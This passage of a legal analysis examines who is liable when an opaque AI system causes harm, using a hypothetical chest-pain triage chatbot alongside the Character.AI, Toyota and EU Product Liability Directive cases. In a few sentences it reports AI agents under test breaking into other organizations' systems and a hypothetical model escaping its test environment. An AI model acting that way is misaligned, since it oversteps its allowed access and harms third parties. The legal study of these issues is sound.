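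In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, declining to hold at that stage that the output was speech. Garcia had complained about what the characters said about sex and suicide. She had also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, did not let them exclude indecent content, and used characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas expressed in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

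The ruling does not bind other courts, and it came at an early stage, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early wins like this one might offer plaintiffs "false hope", though he also thought such suits might overrun the AI industry.

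Conway's distinction gives plaintiffs a reason to sue over choices the developer knowingly made. Someone at Character Technologies decided not to check ages, and a lawyer can ask that person why. The suits against OpenAI over suicides mostly take the same approach. Adam Raine's family challenges features of GPT-4o such as its memory of earlier conversations and its humanlike expressions of empathy. A mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death in a 2026 suit, which CBS News reports in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. These plaintiffs do not have to explain how the network produced any particular sentence.

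Other complaints are more about what the model said. A disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). Two others resemble the triage case. A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practicing medicine without a license (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Even these plaintiffs could point to the known choice to let a general-purpose chatbot give individual medical instructions.

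Plaintiffs are filing more such suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five private complaints in one week of October, along with eight from state attorneys general. The triage patient should follow the Garcia approach and sue over the missing rule for chest pain. If he complained only that the model inexplicably output "rest", a court might rule that he was suing over the model's words.

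Some AI systems may fall outside product liability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model used only within the company that developed it, which escapes its test environment and does damage elsewhere. Because the developer has not sold the model, the victims would probably have to sue for negligence.

### Inferring a defect from the way a product failed

Courts have two related rules for plaintiffs who know that something went wrong but not what. The rule in negligence cases is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case that made it famous, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He could not say who had been careless, and the court held that he did not have to, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

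In product liability, the malfunction doctrine lets a court infer a defect without proof of the specific flaw. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)* allows this inference mainly for products that fail at something they are plainly meant to do. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, the driver does not have to prove which part was faulty. Many states follow this rule, and European Union legislation includes presumptions with a similar purpose.

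| Rule | What the plaintiff must show | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| *Res ipsa loquitur* | Such an accident does not ordinarily happen without negligence | Doubtful: a carefully built model also makes mistakes |
| | The evidence sufficiently rules out other responsible causes, including the plaintiff's own conduct | Likely: the log shows that he described his symptoms accurately |
| | The negligence falls within the defendant's duty to the plaintiff | Yes: he was a user asking for the advice the company sells |
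| Malfunction doctrine | Such an incident ordinarily results from a product defect | Disputed: see below |
| | In this case, the incident was not solely the result of causes other than a defect that existed at the time of sale | Likely: the log identifies the model version, and software does not wear out |

It is hard to say whether an error that occurs 4 times in 1,000 suggests a defect, because the answer depends on the product. A toaster that caught fire that often would be plainly defective, but a blood test that missed only 4 heart attacks in 1,000 might be the best on the market. The man would argue that his symptoms were obvious and that any competent triage service should recognize them every time, while the company would argue that no system interprets human descriptions of pain perfectly. If the court agrees with the company, the malfunction doctrine will not help him, and he will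 need to prove an alternative design in the ordinary way.

When a model keeps learning after its release, the developer may also argue that the defect was not there when the model was sold. Ramos notes that such a system can develop new behavior after it is sold, and that courts have not settled who is responsible. This argument would not help the triage company if the company itself had released the version in the log.

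Some courts reject this kind of inference. Georgia courts have refused to infer a defect where a truck's brakes might have failed because of bad repairs or a heavy trailer, and where airbags did not deploy in a vehicle with 50,000 miles on it. In *Stanley v. Toyota* (2008), a federal case applying Georgia law, Judge Clay Land ruled for the manufacturer although the plaintiff's airbags had not deployed in a serious collision. In *Meade v. Ford Motor Company* (2011), another federal judge held that only experts could provide competent evidence of a defect, because jurors cannot infer one from human experience alone. A judge who took that view would ask the triage patient for an expert who could identify what was wrong with the model, and such an expert might not exist.

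### The Toyota cases

The Toyota litigation shows what plaintiffs can achieve with experts who know a great deal about a system but not why it failed. In 2009 and 2010 the company recalled cars because of possible unintended acceleration, and hundreds of lawsuits followed. Toyota settled the federal economic-loss claims for about $1.6 billion (Insurance Journal, 2013), but claims for injuries and deaths continued. In 2011 US regulators announced that NASA engineers had studied the electronics for months and found no electronic cause for the dangerous accelerations. Toyota usually said that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

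In these cars the accelerator pedal has no mechanical link to the engine. Sensors measure the pedal's position, and a computer works out how far to open the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Throttle control can require tens of thousands of lines of code (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*), but people wrote that code and other people could read it.

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma in September 2007 when it sped out of control and crashed, badly injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs' two software experts, Philip Koopman and Michael Barr, described memory corruption, "task deaths" that could disable the car's safeguards, single faults that could bring down the system, and thousands of global variables, which many parts of a program can change (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). Barr, who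 had read the source code, testified that several of these problems could have caused the crash (Los Angeles Times, *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict*, 2013), but he could not show that any of them did.

The plaintiffs' evidence also included a skid mark about 150 feet long from a locked rear tire, which fitted Bookout's account that she had braked and then pulled the parking brake. Beasley Allen, the law firm that represented the plaintiffs, says Toyota's own tests showed that a properly working car would have stopped before the impact. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" of others, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). Toyota settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages. It had won three earlier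 jury trials over unintended acceleration, but none of those plaintiffs had alleged the software defects that Barr described.

Selna explained the legal reasoning in a separate case the same month. Ida St. John had stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a Georgia school in April 2009. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake the car "just went wild", and that braking did nothing. It crossed the school grounds and hit a brick column at the gym entrance. She died before the ruling, but had already testified under oath.

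Her estate's experts plausibly explained how the safeguards could fail. A single program, which the court called Task X, calculated the throttle angle, checked for failures and switched the car into its safe modes. If Task X stopped running, the throttle angle would freeze, and the safe mode would not start unless the driver took her foot completely off the brake for about a fifth of a second. With the throttle wide open, the brakes could also lose much of their power assistance, especially if she pumped them.

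But St. John's car was standing still with the engine idling, so a frozen throttle would not explain the crash. Something had to open the throttle first. The experts found one bug that they thought could move it from about 6.5 degrees to 84. Selna excluded this evidence because an expert had conceded that the theory could be tested and nobody had tested it. The experts were left with the general point that corrupted memory can make software do almost anything. Selna also barred them from testifying that software had caused the crash, because the link between the flaws they had found and the crash was "too tenuous".

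Selna nevertheless refused to dismiss the design claim. Georgia law did not require the estate to identify a specific defect, and if the jurors believed that St. John had not pressed the accelerator, it would follow that the car had malfunctioned. Toyota's software did not record its own failures, so the lack of direct proof was inconclusive. Selna wrote that records showing no failure would have supported Toyota. He drew on a Georgia case in which a blowout had destroyed the part of the tire that would have shown the defect. The court in that case thought it intolerable for a manufacturer to escape liability because a defect had destroyed the evidence of itself. The experts also did not have to "test the untestable," because one had counted more than 16 million possible combinations of task deaths.

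The estate had also proposed alternative designs, including a brake override that would close the throttle when the driver braked, even if no one knew why it had opened. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, because Toyota had received repeated complaints of engines surging. No jury heard the case that autumn, and in December Toyota entered settlement talks over the remaining federal injury claims.

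The Toyota plaintiffs could show jurors bad code, but the triage patient cannot. An expert can compare a programmer's work with an industry coding standard, but no such standard exists for the value of a single weight. The patient does have a log of the system's output, so he avoids the dispute that dominated both Toyota cases, which was whether the machine had malfunctioned at all. His situation is closer to that of the plaintiffs whose airbags failed, except that he does not have to rule out 50,000 miles of wear or a careless mechanic.

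Selna's treatment of untested theories also suggests that the plaintiff's expert should not testify that some circuit in the network confused heart attacks with muscle strain unless she has tested that theory. The company would ask whether she had altered the circuit and rerun the conversation, and if she had not, a judge might well exclude her testimony. It would be safer for her to report how often the assistant gives dangerous advice with and without the rule for chest pain, since she can test both.

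The St. John ruling has limits as a precedent. Selna was predicting what Georgia's Supreme Court would decide, and he admitted that no Georgia court had clearly allowed circumstantial proof of a design defect. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert evidence has also expressly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not to be reliable. A judge today might be stricter about experts who can say only what could have happened.

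### Bringing the malfunction doctrine into negligence

Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a similar rule for negligence suits against AI developers. Normally a plaintiff must produce some evidence that the developer was careless, or the judge will end the case before a jury considers it. Under his proposal, proof that the model clearly malfunctioned would be enough to send the case to the jury. The jury could then find for the plaintiff without expert testimony on what the developer did wrong, though it would not have to.

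Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers a model that acts much as a human agent might and does something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The second covers behavior that violates a clear or concrete safety expectation of users or third parties. He thinks either would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide.

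The definitions give different results for the triage assistant. A nurse who mistakenly told a heart attack patient to rest might be negligent, but she would not normally have committed a crime or an intentional tort. The man would therefore have to rely on the definition based on safety expectations, which his case seems to satisfy. Many AI errors in medicine, engineering or finance are ordinary bad work like the nurse's, so a court that adopted only the definition based on unlawful conduct would exclude much of the harm they cause.

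Ramakrishnan's main reason for the proposal is that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to, and many may still own shares in those companies. Independent testing organizations depend on the developers for access to the models. Ramakrishnan thinks the existing rule of *res ipsa loquitur* does not solve this problem very well. Older versions require that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which does little to distinguish careless AI developers from careful ones. A newer version, which applies to types of accidents that ordinarily result from negligence, is better but still vague.

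The proposal has a weakness that product liability avoids, because a malfunction may be good evidence that a product is defective but is weaker evidence that somebody was careless. Barrels usually fall out of windows because someone was careless, but language models give wrong answers even when their developers have tested them thoroughly. The judge in *Walters* would not infer negligence from OpenAI's knowledge that its model made mistakes. If jurors are allowed to find a company careless just because its model did something terrible, they may in practice impose strict liability, which Ramakrishnan rejects as the main rule for AI.

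A developer could answer with records of what it tested, found and fixed. This may be the strongest argument for the proposal, since a company that had tested carefully would usually have persuasive evidence for the jury, and one that had avoided testing would have to explain why. The proposal would work less well if users had deliberately manipulated the model. Courts would also have to decide whether "clear" expectations include those that a company's own advertising created. Ramakrishnan accepts that the definition may need refining.

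### Three questions about cause

When people say that nobody knows what caused the man's injury, they may mean any of three things.

| Question | Where the answer would come from | Must the man answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model produce this advice? | Research on the network's internal calculations | Usually not |
| Did the company's product give the advice? | The log, or a copy on his phone | Yes |
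| Did the advice cause his injury? | His own testimony and a cardiologist's | Yes |

The developer's inability to explain the model leaves open only why it produced the advice. Duffourc and Gerke (2024) are more pessimistic in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*. They argue that a black-box system's output cannot always be linked to the actions of a legally responsible party, and they expect gaps in liability where a system worked as designed and its manufacturer followed the safety regulations. A plaintiff does have to link the injury to a defect and not merely to the product, but the man can often do this by experiment. His expert can replay the conversation with the proposed rule in place and see whether the assistant tells him to go to the hospital.

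Showing that the product gave the advice is easy if someone kept a record. It would be much harder if the user had spoken to the assistant aloud and the company had deleted the conversation, or if he had used a copy of a public model on someone else's server.

The medical question may be the hardest. The assistant did not cause the heart attack, so the man can recover only for the additional harm that the delay caused. He must show that he would have gone to the hospital if the assistant had told him to, and that earlier treatment would probably have prevented that harm. Suppose a cardiologist testifies that prompt treatment prevents this kind of damage in 70 of 100 similar patients. That meets the more-likely-than-not standard, so the man can win. If the figure were 40 in 100, he would lose under the traditional rule, although some states allow patients to recover for a lost chance, mostly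 in suits against doctors. He would face the same problem if a nurse had given him the advice.

The reason for the model's answer can matter when more than one company built the system. Suppose the triage company licensed its model from a larger developer and wrote its own instructions. The man can sue the triage company for selling a defective assistant even if he doesn't know whether the model or the instructions were at fault. To hold the larger developer liable as the maker of a component, he would generally have to show that the model itself was defective, or that the developer was substantially involved in integrating it into the assistant and that this made the assistant defective. Conway allowed a claim of this kind against Google because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and had been closely involved in building it. If the larger developer had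 only supplied the model, and nobody could tell whether the model or the instructions were at fault, the triage company might have to pay all the damages.

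## Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union's product liability law

American judges have had to decide for themselves how rules made for cars and water heaters apply to software, but European legislators have decided much of this in advance. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive, and several of its rules on proof exist because injured people cannot find out how complex products work. A directive gives people no claim against a company until their member state writes it into national law, which all 27 states must do for this one by 9 December 2026.

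The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive covered products supplied before that day, so neither would have applied to a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap. A chatbot launched in 2025 stays under the old rules unless its maker later modifies it substantially, which makes it count as a new product. An update or an AI system's continued learning can amount to such a modification. A company that puts a new model into an old chatbot in 2027 may bring it under the new law, especially if the change creates a danger that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

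### Products, defendants and harms

Suppose the triage company launches its assistant in Germany in January 2027, and the man who was told to rest lives in Munich. The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the user's phone or on the company's servers, so he does not have to argue, as Megan Garcia did in Florida, that an app is a product.

The company has one argument left, which is that its assistant merely gave bad advice. Recital 13, a paragraph in the directive's explanatory preamble, excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea under the old directive to an Austrian newspaper, whose health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. No court has ruled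 on the company's argument, but it seems unlikely to succeed, because under the same recital software can cause damage "through its execution", and the assistant computes a new answer for each patient.

The man can sue the triage company as the manufacturer, even if it only put its name on somebody else's system. If it licensed the underlying model, he can also sue the model's developer, provided the model itself was defective. The triage company remains liable for any defective component it chose to include. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, as most leading AI developers are, its importer or authorized representative in the EU is also liable. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is not exempt.

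Disclaimers will protect the company less than they protected OpenAI in *Walters*. A contract cannot exclude this liability, and under recital 31 a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain harms: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological damage, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. An injured person can recover medical bills and lost wages because they follow from the injury. The law does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination, or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that companies sell under their own brands. The seller is liable under this law if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. An investor who lost money on a trade that no one could explain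 would have to rely on contract law or prove fault.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The man need not propose a better design, as plaintiffs in many American states must. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a triage service is arguably similar, since it exists to stop people from ignoring emergencies.

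Recital 32 weakens the argument that nobody could have predicted the assistant's answer. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The company might argue that this sentence does not apply, because it comes in a passage about products that keep learning after they are sold, and the triage assistant does not. But it would be odd if a developer could escape liability because the unexpected behavior had been in the model from the start. The company would then have to rely on the development risk defense, which protects manufacturers where scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

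### Disclosure when there is no explanation to disclose

Article 9 lets a court order the company to hand over relevant evidence once the man has presented enough to make his claim plausible. He could probably do this with a copy of the conversation and his medical records. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the company to present technical material in an easily understandable form.

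This is a bigger change in much of Europe than it would be in the United States, where parties to a lawsuit routinely demand each other's documents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to prepare for it and warns that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

The man can obtain the log, the model version, the results of the 1,000 replays, complaints from other patients, and any messages in which managers discussed sending everyone with chest pain to emergency care. He cannot obtain an explanation of the 4 wrong answers, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Recital 42 extends this slightly to documents that the company must create by "compiling or classifying the available evidence", which would include a table of all earlier complaints about chest pain but probably not a month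 of new interpretability research.

If the company has not yet run the replays, a court might well refuse to order them under Article 9, because running them would produce new evidence rather than organize what exists. The outcome may depend on national law. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order documents newly compiled from existing information, while Finland's limits orders to how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines for disobedience. The man's own expert could question the assistant from outside, as long as the company still offers the same version.

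Disclosure is therefore useful even when the developer has no explanation, because most of what the man needs is in records rather than in the network's weights. A report by the company's engineers that they looked for the cause and failed to find it would also help him under Article 10, because it would be good evidence that he cannot reasonably find it himself.

### When the court presumes a defect

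Article 10 first states the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then sets out rebuttable presumptions, which are facts a court must accept unless the defendant disproves them.

If the company fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires, such as its test results, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. The presumption does not apply if the company truthfully answers that no explanation exists, because it has withheld nothing, but the court would still have to decide whether to believe that answer.

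The court also presumes a defect if the man shows that the assistant breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Under Recital 46, these breaches include failing to equip a product with legally required logging. A medical triage tool may already have to comply with the EU's rules for medical devices. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will add more possible breaches when they take effect, which legislators postponed to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The man can use this presumption without knowing why the model told him to rest, but he needs to know what the company failed to do.

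An "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use has the same effect. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle, whose defect nobody would seriously dispute. The parties could dispute whether 4 wrong answers in 1,000 amount to an obvious malfunction, as they could under the American malfunction doctrine, and the man could easily lose. His chances would be better if the assistant had recommended something no competent service would suggest, such as running up a flight of stairs to see whether the pain got worse.

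### When the court presumes causation

Once the man has established a defect, the court must presume under Article 10(3) that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Under recital 47, the court should decide this mainly by looking at similar cases. Heart damage after delayed treatment is the typical result of a triage tool that misses heart attacks, so the man has a good claim to the presumption.

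The directive's presumption of a causal link could change the outcome. In the American version of the case, the man's claim would usually have failed if a cardiologist testified that prompt treatment prevents such damage in only 40 of 100 patients. Under the presumption, the company would have to disprove the link, and it would point out that the damage would have happened anyway in 60 of 100 cases. The directive does not specify how strong the evidence must be to rebut a presumption, and a German court, which normally expects a party to prove a fact almost to a certainty, might not find 60 percent enough.

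### Excessive difficulty and the inner workings of an AI system

Article 10(4) comes closest to a rule about inexplicability. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof remains excessively difficult for the claimant despite disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

Recital 48 of the European Union directive lists factors that can make a case complex, including the use of machine learning and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by having "to explain the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant has to give arguments that he faces excessive difficulties, but does not have to prove it. He also need not describe the features of the system that make proof hard, since he would need an expert on neural networks to do so.

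The company can contest this. Its best argument is that the man does not need to know how the network works, because he has the log and the replays, which measure how often the assistant fails. This is a reasonable reading of the recital, which concerns links that a claimant could prove *only* by explaining the system. But the company would have to insist that the replays are good evidence, and they show its product giving dangerous advice. The complexity of the network would not make the medical question harder, so the man would do better to rely on Article 10(3) for that question.

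If the claimant persuades the court that proof is too difficult, he must still show that the assistant is likely to be defective. The directive does not define "likely", but recital 48 contrasts it with the usual national standard, which often requires "a high degree of probability", so it must mean something lower. The obvious reading is a probability of more than 50 percent. That would make a real difference to claimants in Germany but would not help those in Ireland, where a civil claimant already wins if a fact is more likely than not. An Irish court might therefore conclude that "likely" must mean something weaker. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

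The replays show when this would matter. Suppose the court has to decide how many dangerous answers per 1,000 the public must tolerate from a triage service when a patient describes these symptoms. Given 4 errors in 1,000 replays, and assuming every error rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chances that the assistant's true error rate exceeds the limit are as follows.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Chance that the true rate is higher | If the man needs near-certainty | If "likely" means over 50% |
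|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99% | He proves a defect | He proves a defect without the presumption |
| 3 in 1,000 | About 82% | He fails | The court presumes a defect |
| 5 in 1,000 | About 44% | He fails | He fails |

Lowering the standard of proof changes the result only if the limit is 3 in 1,000. The court would still have to set the limit, a judgment about safety that would probably decide the case. If the judges think the public may expect the right answer every time from a service that sells exactly this advice, the man wins without any presumption.

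### Rebutting a presumption without an explanation

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and Article 10 does not require it to explain the model to do so. Suppose the limit is 3 in 1,000, and the company replays the conversation another 10,000 times with the same model and settings. If it finds 20 more errors, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit falls from about 82 percent to about 6 percent, which should rebut the presumption of a defect. The company should also test other wordings, since the man's lawyer will ask whether it chose the one conversation on which the assistant does well. Tests from before the accident would be more convincing than tests its lawyers commissioned afterwards.

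The defendant can use the log to rebut causation. It might show that the man wrote that he would never go to a hospital whatever the assistant told him, or that he closed the app before the answer appeared. His medical records might show that the damage was complete before he started typing.

Being unable to explain an output would hurt a developer more when the output might have been right. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a wall, and its manufacturer believes it was avoiding a child. The camera recording shows a child near the road, but nobody can establish that the child caused the swerve. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption if it had a faithful explanation of the swerve, but otherwise it would have to rely on how the car behaves in simulations of the same scene. In the triage case, the output was clearly wrong, because this patient should not have been told to rest, whatever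 the system's reason.

The incentive not to investigate is serious under negligence law and weaker, but still present, under EU product liability law. A company that has run no tests has little damaging material to disclose, but it also has no test results with which to rebut a presumption, and it cannot avoid liability by proving that it took care.

### Whether complex products become liable by default

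Business groups object that these presumptions are too vague. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, has asked the European Commission to issue guidance on them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). The concern is understandable, because almost any product that uses machine learning is complex under recital 48, so a developer's protection may depend on how judges interpret the word "likely".

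If a court presumes both defect and causation, a manufacturer can be held liable even when a defect probably did not cause the injury. Suppose a court finds a 60 percent chance that a product was defective and, if it was, a 60 percent chance that the defect caused the injury. Both are likely, so the court could presume both. The chance that a defect caused the injury is only 36 percent, but the manufacturer must pay unless it produces better evidence.

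American courts have the same problem, since juries there also decide each element separately on the balance of probabilities. Recital 48 of the directive expressly rejects a general reversal of the burden of proof. A claimant who shows only that a product is complicated and that he was hurt will lose. He also needs some evidence of a likely defect, such as the four errors. The company can produce further evidence much more easily than he can, because it has the model and can replay the conversation as often as it likes.

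So "liable by default" overstates developers' liability, although the objection is partly right for small companies that cannot afford large tests and for harms too rare to measure. It is also stronger in some countries, such as Finland and Sweden, whose drafts drop the word "excessive" from "excessive difficulties", so that a claimant would apparently need to show only difficulties. As Reed Smith notes, the directive does not expressly allow member states to vary this threshold, and courts may have to decide whether they can.

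### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the Product Liability Directive and the AI Liability Directive together on 28 September 2022 (Wery, 2022, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA*). The AI Liability Directive concerned claims under national law that depend on proof of fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). The EU now has no general liability regime for AI.

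The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the injured person had sued. It would also have created a presumption of a causal link between a defendant's carelessness and what the AI system did, which is especially hard to prove when the system's behavior cannot be explained. Even if the man could show that the triage company had negligently skipped its tests and that the advice to rest had injured him, he would still have to show that better testing would have changed the advice. Under the proposal, the court would have presumed this if the carelessness was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the link was also excessively difficult to prove.

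The man can manage without these rules because he has a product liability claim. The Product Liability Directive excludes the losses of other claimants, including an applicant whom an AI system rejected because of her ethnicity, the investor with the ruinous trade, and any company that suffers damage. They must prove fault and causation under national law, which may or may not ease that burden when nobody can explain the system.

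This gap became a political issue again in October 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate that divided the parties supporting the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to revive the directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, replied that Europe needed less regulation and already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

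Members of Parliament do not divide as neatly by party as that debate suggests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk counts Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, among the members who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough. The Act may be adequate for preventing such incidents but not for deciding who pays for them, because it provides for fines and gives victims no right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, the AI company whose systems OpenAI's agents entered, because only individuals can claim under it. Parliament cannot revive the proposal by itself. Only the Commission can introduce a new one, and it has shown little sign of wanting to.

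### National laws at the deadline

As of 5 December 2026, several member states are almost certain to miss the 9 December deadline for implementing the Product Liability Directive. When Reed Smith surveyed all 27 states in August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted their laws. Twelve others had drafts, and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

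Germany's parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a software developer's account of the change. Austria published a draft that month, but as of 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

The Commission can take late states to court. It normally starts with a letter of formal notice, which gives a government two months to respond, as it did with other directives in September (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). That does little for a patient in the meantime. If the man lived in Salzburg instead of Munich and Austria had still not passed its new law, he would have to sue under the old one. Austrian judges would have to interpret the old law in line with the new directive as far as the law's wording allowed,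 but they could not add a presumption that the legislature had not enacted. He might then have to sue Austria for the losses its delay had caused him.

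## Whether ignorance is a defence

Even after a patient has shown that a product was defective, its developer may try to escape liability by pleading ignorance. It may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, that it knew of the risk but could not find or remove the defect, or that the system acted on its own. These arguments are easy to confuse because a developer's failure to understand its model seems to support all three, but courts and legislatures have treated them differently.

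### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The European rule grew out of the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects. In the 1970s the European Commission proposed making manufacturers liable even for dangers that science could not yet detect. Critics replied that the cost of insuring against such risks would discourage innovation. *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), an English High Court judgment, recounts the compromise in the 1985 directive. The directive gave manufacturers the development risk defense, which protects them if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states could refuse to allow this defense, and Luxembourg and Finland did.

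The defense is narrower than it sounds. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the Commission complained to the European Court of Justice that Britain had turned the defense into a negligence rule, because the British statute referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The court dismissed the complaint, since no British judge had yet read the statute that way, but it also explained the test. A producer is judged against the objective state of knowledge across all industries, including the most advanced knowledge, provided that it was accessible at the time. The producer's own knowledge and its competitors' normal practice are irrelevant.

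Mr. Justice Burton, who decided the English case, suggested that unpublished research inside one company's laboratory might not be accessible. This could matter for AI because leading developers keep much of their research private. If one of them had a secret method that would have exposed the triage assistant's fault, the triage company could argue that the method was not accessible. The developer that owned the method could hardly make that argument if the man sued it as the maker of the underlying model.

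The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps the defense but extends the period in which knowledge counts. Under the 1985 text, only knowledge at the time of launch mattered. Article 11 of the new directive also refers to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, which for software lasts as long as the maker can supply updates. Suppose the triage company launches its assistant in January 2027, researchers publish a test that would reveal the fault in June, and the man describes his chest pain in September. The old defense might have protected the company, but the new one probably would not. The company could argue that either time is enough because Article 11 joins them with "or", but recital 52 in the preamble mentions only the period of control.

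Member states can still refuse to allow the defense. Under Article 18, a state that wants to keep an existing exclusion must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also introduce a new exclusion for specific categories of products, but only if it shows that the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. Medical AI might well be such a category. *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that a developer selling across Europe may therefore have the defense in some countries but not others.

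Where the defense is available, the triage company must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, which is that the assistant tells some heart attack patients to rest. The company's inability to explain the model does not prove this, because it concerns the cause of the defect. Replaying the conversation would have revealed the defect itself without any insight into neural networks.

Rarer faults are also discoverable in this sense. If a fault appears once in a million runs of a conversation, about 3 million runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At one cent a run, that costs $30,000. The company could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors test less.

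The defense is more plausible for a fault that appears only with odd wording no tester would think to try. Inexplicability does matter here, because nobody can tell from the network's weights which inputs are dangerous, so testers have to guess. But the developer has the burden of proving that no existing method would have found the fault, which will be hard if it cannot say what caused it. The claimant's expert can try every technique published before the accident, and the defense fails if any of them finds the fault.

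### Two New Jersey decisions

American states disagreed about whether makers were liable for undiscoverable dangers, and one court's own rulings seemed inconsistent for a time. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), asbestos companies argued that they could not have warned workers about a danger that scientists had not yet recognized. The court rejected this "state-of-the-art" defense, reasoning that strict liability does not depend on blame, so a court should treat the maker as having known of the danger. A later summary by the New Jersey Courts confirms that makers were liable even for hazards they could not have known about.

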